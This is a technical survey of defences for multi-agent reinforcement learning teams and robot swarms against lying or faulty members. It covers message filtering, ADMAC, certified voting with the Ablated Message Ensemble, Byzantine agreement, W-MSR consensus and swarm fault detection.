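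### Repairing a false message

Giving a message less weight also loses whatever the sender could have reported honestly. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter that tries to recover this information with two neural networks. A detector estimates the probability that each message is false, and a reconstructor replaces the messages that the detector flags. The reconstructor is trained to turn altered messages back into the originals, which the simulator has recorded. It is also trained to leave honest messages unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm. The detector is trained on the true labels and the team's reward.

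The liar in these tests acted normally and changed only its messages. In the Traffic Junction task, it reduced the success rate of a team with attention-based messages from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised the rate to 96.4%. In a harder version, the rate fell from 94.9% to 88.8% and rose to 93.2% with the filter, but the margins of error of 7 to 8 points are larger than these changes. In a hunting task for three predators, lies lowered the team's return by 40%, or by 33% when failed catches carried a penalty. The filter restored the return to nearly its original level.

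Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and trained the liar again. The hunters' return fell by about 30% without the penalty and 20% with it. A filter trained on one liar therefore has much the same weakness as a team trained against one attacker. Their remedy, R-MACRL, keeps a growing population of liars and filters. Each round adds a liar trained against the current mixture of filters and a filter trained against the current mixture of liars. Compared with training a single filter, this raised the expected return by 2% to 11% in the six settings where returns were positive. Two of those settings had two liars in a team of four. These figures are averages, so they do not show how the finished filter would do against a liar trained specifically to beat it.

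Reconstruction has a more basic problem. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, argue that a useful message contains something the receivers don't know, so nobody can restore it once an attacker has replaced it. The tests of Xue and colleagues partly avoided this problem because their liar blended a disturbance into its original message and its training penalised large changes, so some of the original information probably survived. If the speaker in the Comm task sent an unrelated message, a reconstructor could only guess the listener's destination.

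### Weighing each message's advice

ADMAC, the method of Yu and colleagues, estimates how reliable each message is and reduces its effect on the receiver's action accordingly. It does not try to restore messages. The receiver compares each message with its own observations. For example, it has reason to doubt a message that gives the target's location as a place it has already searched.

In most networks, the messages mix in ways that make it hard to reduce the effect of just one. ADMAC therefore turns every message into a separate list of preferences, with one number for each possible action. Agent $i$, with observation $o_i$ and memory $h_i$, adds these lists to its own:

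$$v_i = f_B(h_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_i(m_j)\, f_M(o_i, m_j).$$

Here $f_B$ gives the agent's own preferences, $f_M$ gives those that message $m_j$ suggests, and $w_i(m_j)$ is the estimated reliability, from 0 to 1. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{v}$, where $v$ is the action's total score. Suppose an agent prefers left to right by 2 points, so it goes left 88% of the time. If a false message adds 5 points to right, the chance of going left falls to 5% at full weight, but only to 82% at a weight of 0.1.

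The reliability estimator learns from about 300,000 labelled messages, some honest and some altered, either at random or by an attack that uses knowledge of the network. A message counts as reliable if it gives above-average support to the action the agent would most probably have chosen without interference. An altered message can therefore count as reliable if it happens to support that action enough, and an honest one can count as unreliable.

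Yu and colleagues tested ADMAC in three tasks with five agents each and four kinds of attack that it had not trained on. They measured how long the agents took to finish as the share of altered messages rose. ADMAC did best overall, ahead of an undefended team, adversarial training and the Ablated Message Ensemble described below. When the researchers replaced the estimator with one that was always right, the team did better still, so errors in judging messages account for part of the remaining loss in performance. But three of the four attacks had the same aim as one used in training, to make the agent's best action less likely.

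ADMAC works only where agents choose from a fixed list of actions. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that it is less robust when messages carry information that no other agent has, because the receiver then has little to check them against.

### Voting over small subsets

None of these methods limits the damage from a lie that the receiver believes. In ADMAC, one message with full weight and strong enough preferences can outweigh all the others. Sun, Zheng and colleagues' *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* introduces the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), which limits each message to a fixed share of the votes.

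Each of $N$ agents receives $N-1$ messages, and at every step the attacker may arbitrarily rewrite up to $C$ of them. The attacked messages must be a minority, $C < (N-1)/2$, and the agent isn't told which they are. During training, with no attacker present, the agent learns a base policy $\hat\pi$ that uses its own history and only $k$ messages, picked at random at each step. After deployment, the agent applies $\hat\pi$ to every possible subset of $k$ messages. If its actions are discrete, it takes the one $\hat\pi$ outputs for the most subsets. If they are continuous, it takes the median of each action component across the subsets.

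Suppose an agent receives nine messages and two are false. Of the 36 possible pairs, 21 are clean, meaning they contain only true messages, and these are a majority. Of the 84 possible subsets of three, only 35 are clean, so an attacker that influences the other 49 controls the majority. The table gives further counts.

| Messages per subset ($k$) | Clean subsets, two of nine messages false | Most false messages that leave a clean majority |
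|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 4 |
| 2 | 21 of 36 (58%) | 2 |
| 3 | 35 of 84 (42%) | 1 |
| 4 | 35 of 126 (28%) | 1 |

Small subsets protect better, but they give the base policy less information. In the tests, a larger subset size $k$ raised the reward when nobody attacked.

### What the certificates cover

For continuous actions, AME's certificate requires a clean majority:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

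Subsets of one always satisfy this condition if fewer than half the messages are false. When the condition holds, each component of the chosen action lies between the lowest and highest values that $\hat\pi$ outputs for clean subsets, because a median can't fall outside the range of the clean values if they are more than half of the total. For example, if $\hat\pi$ outputs speeds of 40 and 50 miles per hour for clean subsets, the car will drive at a speed from 40 to 50. But a value between two safe ones isn't always safe. If $\hat\pi$ outputs steering left around an obstacle for some clean subsets and right for others, the permitted range includes driving straight into it.

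The certificate for the long-term reward allows for such differences. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the permitted range, and $\epsilon_P$ the largest total difference in their probabilities of leading to each next state. If $V^{\hat\pi}(s)$ is the base policy's expected reward from state $s$ without an attack, AME's expected reward under any permitted attack is at least

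$$V^{\hat\pi}(s) - \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest value, ignoring sign, that any policy can have. This can be a very weak guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $V_{\max} = 100$, $\epsilon_R = 0$ and $\epsilon_P$ of only 0.01, the permitted loss is 99.

For a fixed list of actions, the condition concerns the number of votes $u_{\max}$ for the winning action:

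$$u_{\max} > \binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}.$$

The right-hand side is the number of subsets that contain a false message, which is 15 in the example with pairs. A winning action with at least 16 votes must therefore have at least one from a clean pair. This certifies the action as "benign", meaning that $\hat\pi$ would choose it for some subset of the unaltered messages. The agent can check the condition at every step if it knows $C$. If both this condition and the clean-majority condition hold throughout a game, AME's total reward under attack is no lower than the lowest total that $\hat\pi$ could get using random subsets without an attack.

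A benign action may still be a bad one. Suppose the 21 clean pairs cast 14 votes for left, 6 for stopping and 1 for right, and the attacker makes the other 15 pairs vote for right. Right wins with 16 votes and the certificate holds, although 20 of the 21 clean pairs chose something else. If the clean pairs split between only two actions, the more popular one needs at least 19 of their votes to be sure of winning under any attack. The reward guarantee has a similar weakness, because the lowest total includes games in which the base policy happened to receive the least helpful messages at every step.

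Sun, Zheng and colleagues point out that real attackers can rarely control every subset that contains one of their messages, so AME may work well even when its conditions are not met.

### How AME performed

Sun, Zheng and colleagues tested AME in two simulated tasks. In FoodCollector, nine agents look for food of their own colour and tell one another where they have seen it. In InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers and share the demand they observe. The attacker sent false messages to one agent. AME used pairs of messages, which guarantees that most pairs contain no false message when at most two messages are false.

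With one or two false messages, AME earned about as much as it did with none, even when the attacker had learned to do as much harm as possible. With three, more than its guarantee covers, it still earned more than an undefended agent or one trained against two learned attackers. Under strong attacks, those other agents sometimes did worse than agents that never communicated. Adversarial training, which had protected vehicles against small changes, worked no better here than having no defence. Sun, Zheng and colleagues suspect that the adversarially trained agents couldn't adapt to such large changes when any of the messages might be false.

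AME also worked with learned messages, in a task where nine agents classify handwritten digits. It stayed accurate even when six of the eight messages to each agent were random noise, perhaps because random messages don't all push the vote in the same direction.

In FoodCollector and InventoryManager, one agent's actions do not affect another's, and the agents help one another only by sharing information. The tests therefore don't show how AME performs when agents have to act together, for example to carry a heavy object. The proofs also treat the other agents' policies as fixed.

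AME's performance depends on how much the honest messages overlap. If only one of nine senders knows an important fact, its message appears in 8 of the 36 pairs, and the other 28 can outvote it. The vote can therefore discard a true message from a single agent much as it would a false one. When Yu and colleagues compared AME with ADMAC, AME performed poorly even without an attack, which they attribute to this problem. In one of their tasks, each agent knows only where its own treasure is and has to rely on others to collect it, so the information is never duplicated.

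Their tests were difficult for AME for another reason. With five agents, each receives four messages, so if even one is false, most subsets will be free of it only when each subset contains a single message. In part of the study, the attacker altered each message with probability 0.3. Two or more of the four would then be false about 35% of the time, and in those cases AME would have no guarantee.

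Larger teams can use larger subsets, but voting over all of them takes far more computation. With 30 agents and three false messages, five is the largest subset size at which most subsets contain no false messages, and there are 118,755 subsets of that size. AME can instead vote over a random sample of subsets, but its guarantee then holds only with some probability at each step. In the nine-message example, a random sample of five pairs contains mostly clean pairs 66% of the time, so a long game will almost certainly include steps where it does not. In FoodCollector, however, AME remained more robust than the other defences even when it used one random pair.

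Another way to allow larger subsets is to remove suspicious messages first. Sun, Zheng and colleagues compare the action that each message suggests on its own with the median suggestion, and in a small test the two false senders stood out clearly. With 30 agents and three false messages, removing one false message would raise the largest safe subset from five messages to eight. If the agent removed an honest message instead, only 35% of the subsets of eight would contain no false messages.

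The certificate covers messages but not actions, so a carrier that does nothing still makes the lift fail. $C$ also limits the number of false messages rather than the number of liars, and one liar may corrupt several of the messages an agent receives if honest agents relay what they hear.

### Later work

Recent methods have mostly addressed damaged or missing messages. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* that teams often rely on a few communication channels. With one existing method, 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the traffic. Their method, DMAC, trains an adversary to find and block the most important channels, then retrains the team to communicate without them. They report that, against learned attacks on four tasks, DMAC improved robustness over earlier defences by 48% to 82% for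 one communication method and 54% to 99% for another. Blocking a channel removes information but doesn't mislead anyone. A team that spreads its information over more channels might also have the overlap that AME needs, which would be worth testing.

*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) changes the format of the messages. Its method, Herm, encodes each fact, such as an enemy's health, by combining fixed random vectors that are nearly perpendicular, so noise is unlikely to turn one fact into another. A receiver can decode the facts by reversing the operations. Song and colleagues report that Herm did better on noisy channels than several methods, including some they had strengthened with AME. But a compromised member could encode a false observation just as clearly as a true one. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) likewise tests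 its messages under data loss and heavy compression.

None of these three methods comes with a guarantee against messages that an attacker can rewrite at will, so they don't improve on AME's certificate. Herm's readable messages could make lies easier to detect, since a receiver could compare a reported position or health value directly with its own observations.

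## Agreement and learning among agents when some lie

AME protects each receiver separately, so two honest agents can still reach different decisions. A liar can cause this by sending them different messages. Suppose the third carrier tells one teammate that it will lift and the other that it won't, and then idles. The teammate that expects a lift tries to carry the object and earns nothing, while the other works alone and earns 2. If both had received the true message, they would have earned 4 in total.

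Computer engineers face the same problem when a broken component sends conflicting readings to different parts of a system. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) restates it as a story about an army. A commanding general sends messengers to his lieutenants with an order to attack or retreat, and any general, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution is a procedure that must ensure that all loyal lieutenants follow the same order, and that they follow the commander's order if he is loyal. A team can pool its observations by running this procedure once for each member, with that member as the commander. All honest members then have the same list of reports and can apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote.

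### Three generals and one traitor

Three generals cannot solve the problem if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying, or the commander is a traitor who sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases. He must attack if the commander is loyal, so he must also attack if the commander is a traitor. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant whom the commander orders to retreat must always retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

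In general, coping with $f$ traitors takes at least $3f+1$ generals. If a procedure worked for $3f$ generals, three generals could run it by each playing $f$ of the roles. A single traitor would then control only $f$ roles, which the procedure can tolerate, so three generals could cope with one traitor, and that is impossible.

Requiring only approximate agreement does not make the problem solvable. Suppose the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, and the commander uses 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who ends up with a time of 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one with 1:50 or later retreats. Anyone in between copies the other lieutenant's decision, or retreats if the other is also undecided. A solution to the approximate problem would therefore also solve the exact problem, which is impossible for three generals.

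With four generals and at most one traitor, one extra round of messages is enough for the loyal ones to agree. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he has, or retreats if there is no majority. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies of the order and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they have the same three orders and make the same choice.

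Tolerating more traitors requires more rounds of relaying, and the number of messages grows quickly. Sending one general's order takes 9 messages with four generals and one traitor, 156 with seven generals and two traitors, and 3,609 with ten generals and three traitors. The procedure also assumes that every message arrives, and that receivers know who sent it and notice when a message is missing.

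The bound of $3f+1$ applies when a traitor can misreport what others said. Unforgeable signatures prevent this. A lieutenant can no longer invent an order from the commander, and two conflicting signed orders prove that the commander is a traitor. Lamport and colleagues show that agreement is then possible for any number of generals and traitors.

However, a signature proves only who sent a message. If a compromised agent signs a false sensor reading and sends it to everyone, the honest agents will all agree on the false reading. A later step, such as the majority vote, has to outweigh it, and that step fails if most of the reports are false.

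### Averaging when a neighbour lies

Robots and sensors often have to agree on a number, such as a direction or a temperature, while communicating only with nearby members. The usual method is repeated averaging, where each agent replaces its value with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values. One liar that never changes its value can control the result. Suppose four honest agents hold 10, 12, 14 and 16, a liar keeps sending 100, and every agent communicates with every other. With equal weights, the honest agents all hold 30.4 after one round and about 91 after ten.

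LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a simple remedy called W-MSR (for "weighted mean-subsequence-reduced"). Each agent compares its neighbours' values with its own. It drops the $f$ highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $f$, and does the same with the lowest values below its own. It then averages the rest:

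$$x_i[t+1] = \sum_{j \in K_i[t]} w_{ij}[t]\, x_j[t].$$

Here $K_i[t]$ contains agent $i$ itself and the neighbours whose values it kept in round $t$. The weights $w_{ij}[t]$ add up to 1, and each is at least some fixed positive number. An agent needs to know $f$, but not the layout of the network or which of its neighbours are lying.

The table works through one round of the example with $f = 1$ and equal weights.

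| Own value | Dropped from above | Dropped from below | Values averaged | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | none | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 13 |
| 12 | 100 | 10 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |
| 14 | 100 | 10 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |
| 16 | 100 | 10 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |

A second round gives 13.75, 14, 14 and 14, and the agents eventually settle on 14.

The honest agents' values always stay within the range of their starting values, here 10 to 16. An agent keeps a liar's value above its own only after dropping $f$ others that are at least as high. There are at most $f$ liars and the agent has kept one liar's value, so at least one of the dropped values is honest. Any false value the agent keeps is therefore no higher than some honest one, and the same argument applies in reverse to values below the agent's own.

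W-MSR doesn't guarantee the correct average, though. The honest agents' starting values average 13, but they settled on 14 because three of them kept discarding the lowest honest value, while the agent that held it discarded none of their values. A liar that always reports the highest honest value instead of 100 is less conspicuous and does slightly more harm, since the agents then settle at about 14.2.

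This is acceptable when any value in the honest range will do, such as when working sensors measure the same thing and differ only slightly. It is a problem when one honest agent knows something the others don't. If one of five thermometers is next to a fire, its neighbours will drop its reading as they would a lie. AME's vote has the same weakness.

### Which networks are robust enough

In some networks, dropping extreme values prevents agreement even if no agent lies. Suppose eight honest agents form two groups of four, and each agent has links to the other three in its group and to one agent in the other group. One group starts at 10 and the other at 20. With $f = 1$, every agent drops the only value it receives from the other group, so no agent ever changes its value.

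By the traditional measure, this network is well connected, since an attacker would have to remove four agents to split it. According to LeBlanc and colleagues, methods that use knowledge of the wider network can reach agreement if splitting it requires removing at least $2f+1$ agents, which is three here. W-MSR uses only local information and needs a stronger property of the network's links, which LeBlanc and colleagues call robustness (distinct from the robustness of a team's reward). A network is $r$-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of agents with no shared members, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbours outside its own group. The network of two groups of four is only 1-robust.

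W-MSR works if the network is $(2f+1)$-robust. This robustness means that either the group of honest agents with the highest value or the group with the lowest contains an agent with at least $2f+1$ neighbours outside its group. At most $f$ of those neighbours are liars, so at least $f+1$ are honest, and their values are either all lower or all higher than the agent's own. The agent drops at most $f$ values on that side, so at least one honest value remains and moves the agent's value towards the others.

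This argument requires only $f+1$ honest neighbours outside the group. A fully connected team of $3f+1$ agents meets this requirement because at least $2f+1$ are honest, so at least $f+1$ honest agents are outside the smaller of any two disjoint honest groups. W-MSR can therefore match the Byzantine generals bound in a fully connected team.

Three agents are too few to guarantee agreement if the liar can send different values to different neighbours. Suppose two honest agents hold 10 and 14, and the liar sends 5 to the first and 20 to the second. Each honest agent receives one value above its own and one below, drops both and does not change its value. But if the liar has to broadcast one value to both agents, the gap between their values halves every round, whatever the liar sends. LeBlanc and colleagues reserve the word "Byzantine" for agents that can send different values to different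 neighbours, and call those that must broadcast "malicious".

The limit $f$ can apply to the whole network or to each honest agent's neighbours. If it applies to neighbours, a large network can tolerate many liars as long as they are spread out. LeBlanc and colleagues also show how to build robust networks. A fully connected group of five is 3-robust, which is enough to tolerate one liar, and the network stays 3-robust as it grows if each new agent connects to at least three existing members.

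Proofs about agreement are easy to get wrong. The informal argument about three generals is correct, but Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be suspicious of it because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. A computer-checked proof of the W-MSR algorithm in *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) exposed imprecise wording in the algorithm's main theorem and several gaps in the original proof.

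### Learning from a neighbour's estimates

Most of the attacks in earlier sections begin after training. Agents that train without a central computer are vulnerable during training, because they learn partly from what their neighbours send them. In the usual setting, each agent observes the full state and everyone's actions but only its own reward. The team's goal is to maximise the average of its members' rewards, so agents must exchange estimates to learn about each other's rewards.

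Each agent $i$ keeps a model of the team's average reward, $\phi^\top \lambda^i$, where the vector $\phi$ describes the current state and actions and $\lambda^i$ holds the agent's parameters. After earning a reward $r^i$, it corrects the parameters, sends them to its neighbours and averages the ones it receives:

$$\tilde\lambda^i = \lambda^i + \alpha\,(r^i - \phi^\top \lambda^i)\,\phi, \qquad \lambda^i_{\text{new}} = \sum_j c_{ij}\, \tilde\lambda^j .$$

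Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $c_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. Each agent also trains a critic in the same way, then uses both estimates to improve its own policy.

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, show that one agent can take over this process by leaving out the averaging step. It learns from its own reward, ignores what the others send and keeps sending its own parameters. Like the liar that always sends 100, it never moves towards the others, so they move towards it. Figura and colleagues prove that every honest agent's estimates converge to those of the compromised agent. The honest agents then improve their policies for its reward, even though their algorithm is meant to serve the team.

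They tested the attack on a 6-by-6 grid, where five agents each tried to reach their own goal without colliding. After 200 training episodes without an attack, all five had learned to reach their goals. With one compromised agent, the other four did poorly, and only the compromised agent had reached its goal in the final positions the paper shows.

This test shows that honest agents can fail to learn their own task, but it doesn't measure how much they could help the attacker. The other agents affected the compromised agent's reward only through collisions, so those that adopted its reward had reason only to stay out of its way. An attacker that needed its teammates' help might gain much more.

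### Reducing each message to one number

Applying W-MSR's trimming to each parameter separately keeps honest agents' parameters bounded, but a liar can still push several of them into a harmful combination. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Three honest agents earn 1, 2 and 3 in state 0, and −3, −2 and −1 in state 1, so the averages are 2 and −2. The agents model the average as $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 s$, where $s$ is the state, so the correct parameters are 2 and −4. A liar keeps sending 5 and −10. Although the agents drop the highest and lowest value of each parameter, their estimate for state 0 rises above 3, more than any honest agent earns there.

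Methods that remove the liar's influence on whole vectors need far more honest agents, because the number required grows with the number of liars multiplied by the number of parameters. Even the small neural networks that Figura and colleagues used have over 900 parameters each, so coping with a single liar could take hundreds of honest agents.

Their solution is to reduce each neighbour's message to one number before trimming. All the agents use the same $\phi$, and an honest update changes the parameters only in that direction. Agent $i$ can therefore estimate how far neighbour $j$'s reward differed from the prediction:

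$$\epsilon^{ij} = \frac{\phi^\top(\tilde\lambda^j - \lambda^i)}{\alpha\,\|\phi\|^2}.$$

If the two agents started with the same parameters, this equals $r^j - \phi^\top\lambda^j$, the error agent $j$ found. Agent $i$ applies W-MSR to these errors and uses the resulting average to update its own parameters. A liar can influence only one number at each step, however many parameters it sends.

Suppose the honest agents in the example already hold the correct parameters and are in state 0. With a learning rate of 0.05, the three honest agents' errors are −1, 0 and 1, while the liar's message gives an error of $(5-2)/0.05 = 60$, which each honest agent drops. In the simulation, the estimates no longer rose above the range of honest rewards.

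Figura and colleagues prove that the honest agents' estimates eventually agree and stay within a limited distance of the correct ones, and that their policies come close to a local optimum. The proof requires a $(2f+1)$-robust network, estimates that are linear in the parameters, and compromised agents whose policies eventually converge. The possible error is larger when honest agents' rewards differ more. If all honest agents receive the same reward, the error disappears and false messages cannot harm the learning. But agents with the same reward and a full view of the state would have little to learn from one another.

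They then tested a neural-network version on the grid with five agents, training for 10,000 episodes and averaging five runs. The compromised agent either ignored the others' parameters, always sent the same ones, or sent estimates that it had trained to lower the honest agents' rewards. The honest agents did poorly under all three attacks without trimming, but learned near-optimal policies with trimming at $f = 1$. When every agent was honest, trimming barely affected performance.

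The proof does not cover this version. Its agents reduce messages to one number only in each network's output layer. In the other layers, they trim the parameters one by one, as in the method that failed in the example. The results are encouraging, but an attack aimed at those layers might do better than the three that Figura and colleagues tried.

### Exact learning when only the links fail

Trimming biases the result because it makes the exchange of information one-sided. In the averaging example, the agent at 10 used the others' values while they ignored its value, so the group settled on 14 instead of 13. The method in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) avoids this by checking messages against relayed copies instead of dropping extreme values.

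Their agents keep a table of $Q$-values, which estimate the total future cost of taking a joint action $u$ in a state $x$. When the team takes action $u$ in state $x$, agent $i$ updates its entry:

$$Q^i_{x,u} \leftarrow Q^i_{x,u} - \beta \sum_{j}\big(Q^i_{x,u} - Q^j_{x,u}\big) + \alpha\Big(c^i + \gamma \min_{u'} Q^i_{x',u'} - Q^i_{x,u}\Big).$$

The term with $\beta$ pulls the agent's estimate towards those of the agents it trusts. The term with $\alpha$ corrects the estimate using the agent's own cost $c^i$ and the next state $x'$. If any two agents that exchange values always trust each other equally, the pulls cancel out across the team, and averaging introduces no bias.

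The attacker can alter or block messages on up to $L$ links in each round of communication. Every agent first sends its value to its neighbours, which then pass on the values they received. In the first round, the attack can corrupt the copies held by at most $2L$ agents, because each link has an agent at either end. In the second, it can corrupt at most $L$ more copies on their way to any one agent. An agent can therefore receive at most $3L$ false copies of another's value, and it accepts a value only if at least $3L+1$ copies match. (This looks like the generals' bound, but it counts copies, not agents.)

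Two agents that exchange values must have at least $6L+1$ neighbours in common for enough true copies to get through, where either agent also counts if they are direct neighbours. At least $4L+1$ of these neighbours receive the true value in the first round, and at least $3L+1$ copies survive the second. Pairs that don't meet this condition must have no neighbours in common, so that an attacker cannot make one agent accept a value while the other rejects the reply. If the pairs that do meet it link the whole team, the method behaves exactly like the original algorithm on a different network with no attack. Lee and Panagou prove that it then learns the optimal values with probability 1, provided the agents keep trying every action in every state.

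The condition requires a dense network. Lee and Panagou's construction for one attacked link has seven central agents that each connect to everyone, so the smallest team has eight members. For two attacked links, the construction needs 13 central agents. A computer can check the condition quickly, whereas checking whether a network is $r$-robust is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network.

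In a simulation, ten agents learned which two robots to assign to each of six tasks. The attacker corrupted one randomly chosen link per round, replacing values with 10,000. Under this attack, the new method chose the same pair for all six tasks as the original algorithm did without an attack, while an earlier method based on trimming chose a different pair for four. The network was 4-robust, which is more than the trimming method needs for one liar, so that method's mistakes can't be due to a weak network. Lee and Panagou do not report how much worse the different pairs would be.

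The guarantee holds only if every agent is honest. Treating all of a compromised agent's links as under attack does not extend the guarantee to that case, because each agent in a suitable network has at least $6L+1$ links and the method tolerates attacks on only $L$. A compromised agent can also send the same false value to everyone. All the relayed copies then match, which proves where the value came from but not that it is true.

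Lee and Panagou cite an earlier result that exact learning is generally impossible when agents themselves can lie. Suppose five agents report 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. The correct average is 14 if all are honest, but 13 if the agent that reports 18 is lying. The messages are the same in both cases, so no method can always find the correct average. A guarantee that covers compromised agents, like the one for the resilient method of Figura and colleagues, therefore has to allow for some error.

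### Agreement does not control actions

All these methods protect the values that honest agents exchange. But a traitorous general can follow the message procedure perfectly and then keep his troops in camp. The loyal generals will still attack together, as agreed, but they may lose without him. For this reason, Sun and Wang model adversarial attacks as overwritten actions.

Figura and colleagues acknowledge that agents in their setting have difficulty resisting harmful actions because they don't know one another's policies. Their honest agents try to learn the best policy for an environment that includes the compromised agent, whatever it does. If the third carrier idles throughout training, the best the other two can learn is to work alone. The grid tests barely address this problem because agents there can affect one another's rewards only by colliding.

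A compromised agent can also wait until after deployment to misbehave. Suppose the third carrier lifts properly and sends only true messages during training. The honest carriers correctly learn to lift, and the filter has nothing to remove. If the third carrier then stops lifting after deployment, the team earns nothing, even though every value the carriers exchanged was correct.

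## Faulty and malicious robots in teams and swarms

A robot swarm is a large group of simple robots with no leader, in which each robot acts on what it senses nearby. Many swarm tasks need several working robots at once, and a broken robot can get in the way of the others, so swarms can be less robust than engineers long assumed from their size. That assumption fits jobs that any one robot could finish alone. If each robot had a 10% chance of failing during such a job, a swarm of ten would fail about once in ten billion tries.

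### Why failed motors are worse than a dead robot

*Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) examined a swarm designed to find a target and surround it, as marine robots might surround an oil spill. The robots use radio contact to stay together. A robot turns back if it loses contact with a neighbour and few of its other neighbours can still reach that robot. Winfield and Nembrini listed six possible faults in a robot and judged how each would affect five group behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had a minor effect and six were serious. All the serious ones involved a robot that could no longer travel but stayed in the radio network. Its neighbours keep close to it, so it can hold the whole swarm in place. A robot that loses all power does the least harm, because the others treat it as an obstacle.

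They also tried a simple reliability model. Let $p_1$ be the probability that a robot's motors fail and $p_6$ the probability that it fails completely. If one anchored robot is enough to stop the swarm, the probability that a swarm of $N$ robots works is

$$R = (1-p_1)^N - p_6^N.$$

Adding robots makes it less likely that all of them fail completely, but more likely that at least one becomes an anchor. With $p_1 = 0.001$ and $p_6 = 0.1$, the best size is only three or four robots. The model is too pessimistic, because in simulation a swarm could sometimes pull free of an anchored robot. Winfield and Nembrini still concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust, and that this robustness takes no special effort from the designer.

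Winfield later took a less favourable view. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield (2013) induced failures in a swarm of ten real e-puck robots as it moved towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could tell whether the beacon's light reached it, but not from where. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than those in the shade, which made the swarm drift towards the beacon. This effect needs at least five robots. The table gives the average time the swarm took to leave the failed robots behind, over ten runs each.

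| Failure | Average time |
|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 s |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 s |

One dead robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, which is well within the variation between runs, but one robot with failed motors delayed it by more than nine minutes. With two such robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs. Up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones because they were following their normal rule of staying near their neighbours, so some of this loss was avoidable in principle.

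### Reliability and swarm size

To estimate what happens in larger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield used a standard model in which a system of $N$ parts works as long as at least $k$ of them do. If each robot runs for an average time $M$ before it fails, the probability that the swarm still works at time $t$ is

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i} \left(e^{-t/M}\right)^i \left(1-e^{-t/M}\right)^{N-i}.$$

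They set $M$ to eight hours, a figure from the failure records of 13 other robots. With ten robots and $k = 5$, reliability starts to fall rapidly after about 100 minutes. This version ignores anchoring, so they made a second one. In the second version, the swarm works only if at least 90% of its robots work, and $t$ is the time the swarm needs to leave behind a robot with failed motors.

That time grows in proportion to the number of robots, $N$. On average, the swarm has to travel half its diameter to get clear of a failed robot. Its diameter grows with $\sqrt{N}$, and its speed falls with $1/\sqrt{N}$. The measured 879 seconds for ten robots gives 87.9 seconds per robot.

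A swarm of 20 therefore needs about 29 minutes to get clear, during which 1.2 robots are expected to fail. In the model, a swarm of this size can tolerate two failures, and its reliability is about 0.9. A swarm of 40 needs 59 minutes, during which 4.6 robots are expected to fail, but it can tolerate only four failures, and its reliability is about 0.5. With more dependable robots that run for 24 hours on average before failing, a swarm of 70 is as reliable as the swarm of 20 above.

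Only the data for ten robots come from hardware. The decline with size is an extrapolation, and the 90% rule is particularly uncertain. It counts two failures among ten robots as failure of the whole swarm, although the real swarm recovered in six of ten runs. An anchored robot in a swarm of 100 might also hold back only the robots near it. The conclusion applies to tasks that depend on robots interacting. Losing a few robots matters much less when each one can do the whole job alone and extra robots only speed it up.

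### How robots detect faults in one another

Bjerknes and Winfield argue that large swarms need something like an immune system, with which healthy robots recognise failed ones and limit their influence. In *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009) describe an early method, modelled on fireflies, in which each robot flashes its lights in time with its neighbours and treats any robot that stops flashing as faulty. They report that this method detected failed robots correctly and promptly, both on real robots and in simulation. Swarms in which working robots repaired failed ones could survive fairly high failure rates, but the repairs were only simulated.

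A robot with failed motors may keep flashing, so this test can miss the fault that did the most harm to the e-pucks. In *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots*, Christensen has the robot examine itself instead. He recorded sensor data from real robots in three tasks, before and after introducing faults, and trained neural networks to tell the two apart. A robot that detects a fault in itself stops flashing to warn the others. This relies on the faulty robot to signal its own fault, and a hijacked robot can keep flashing.

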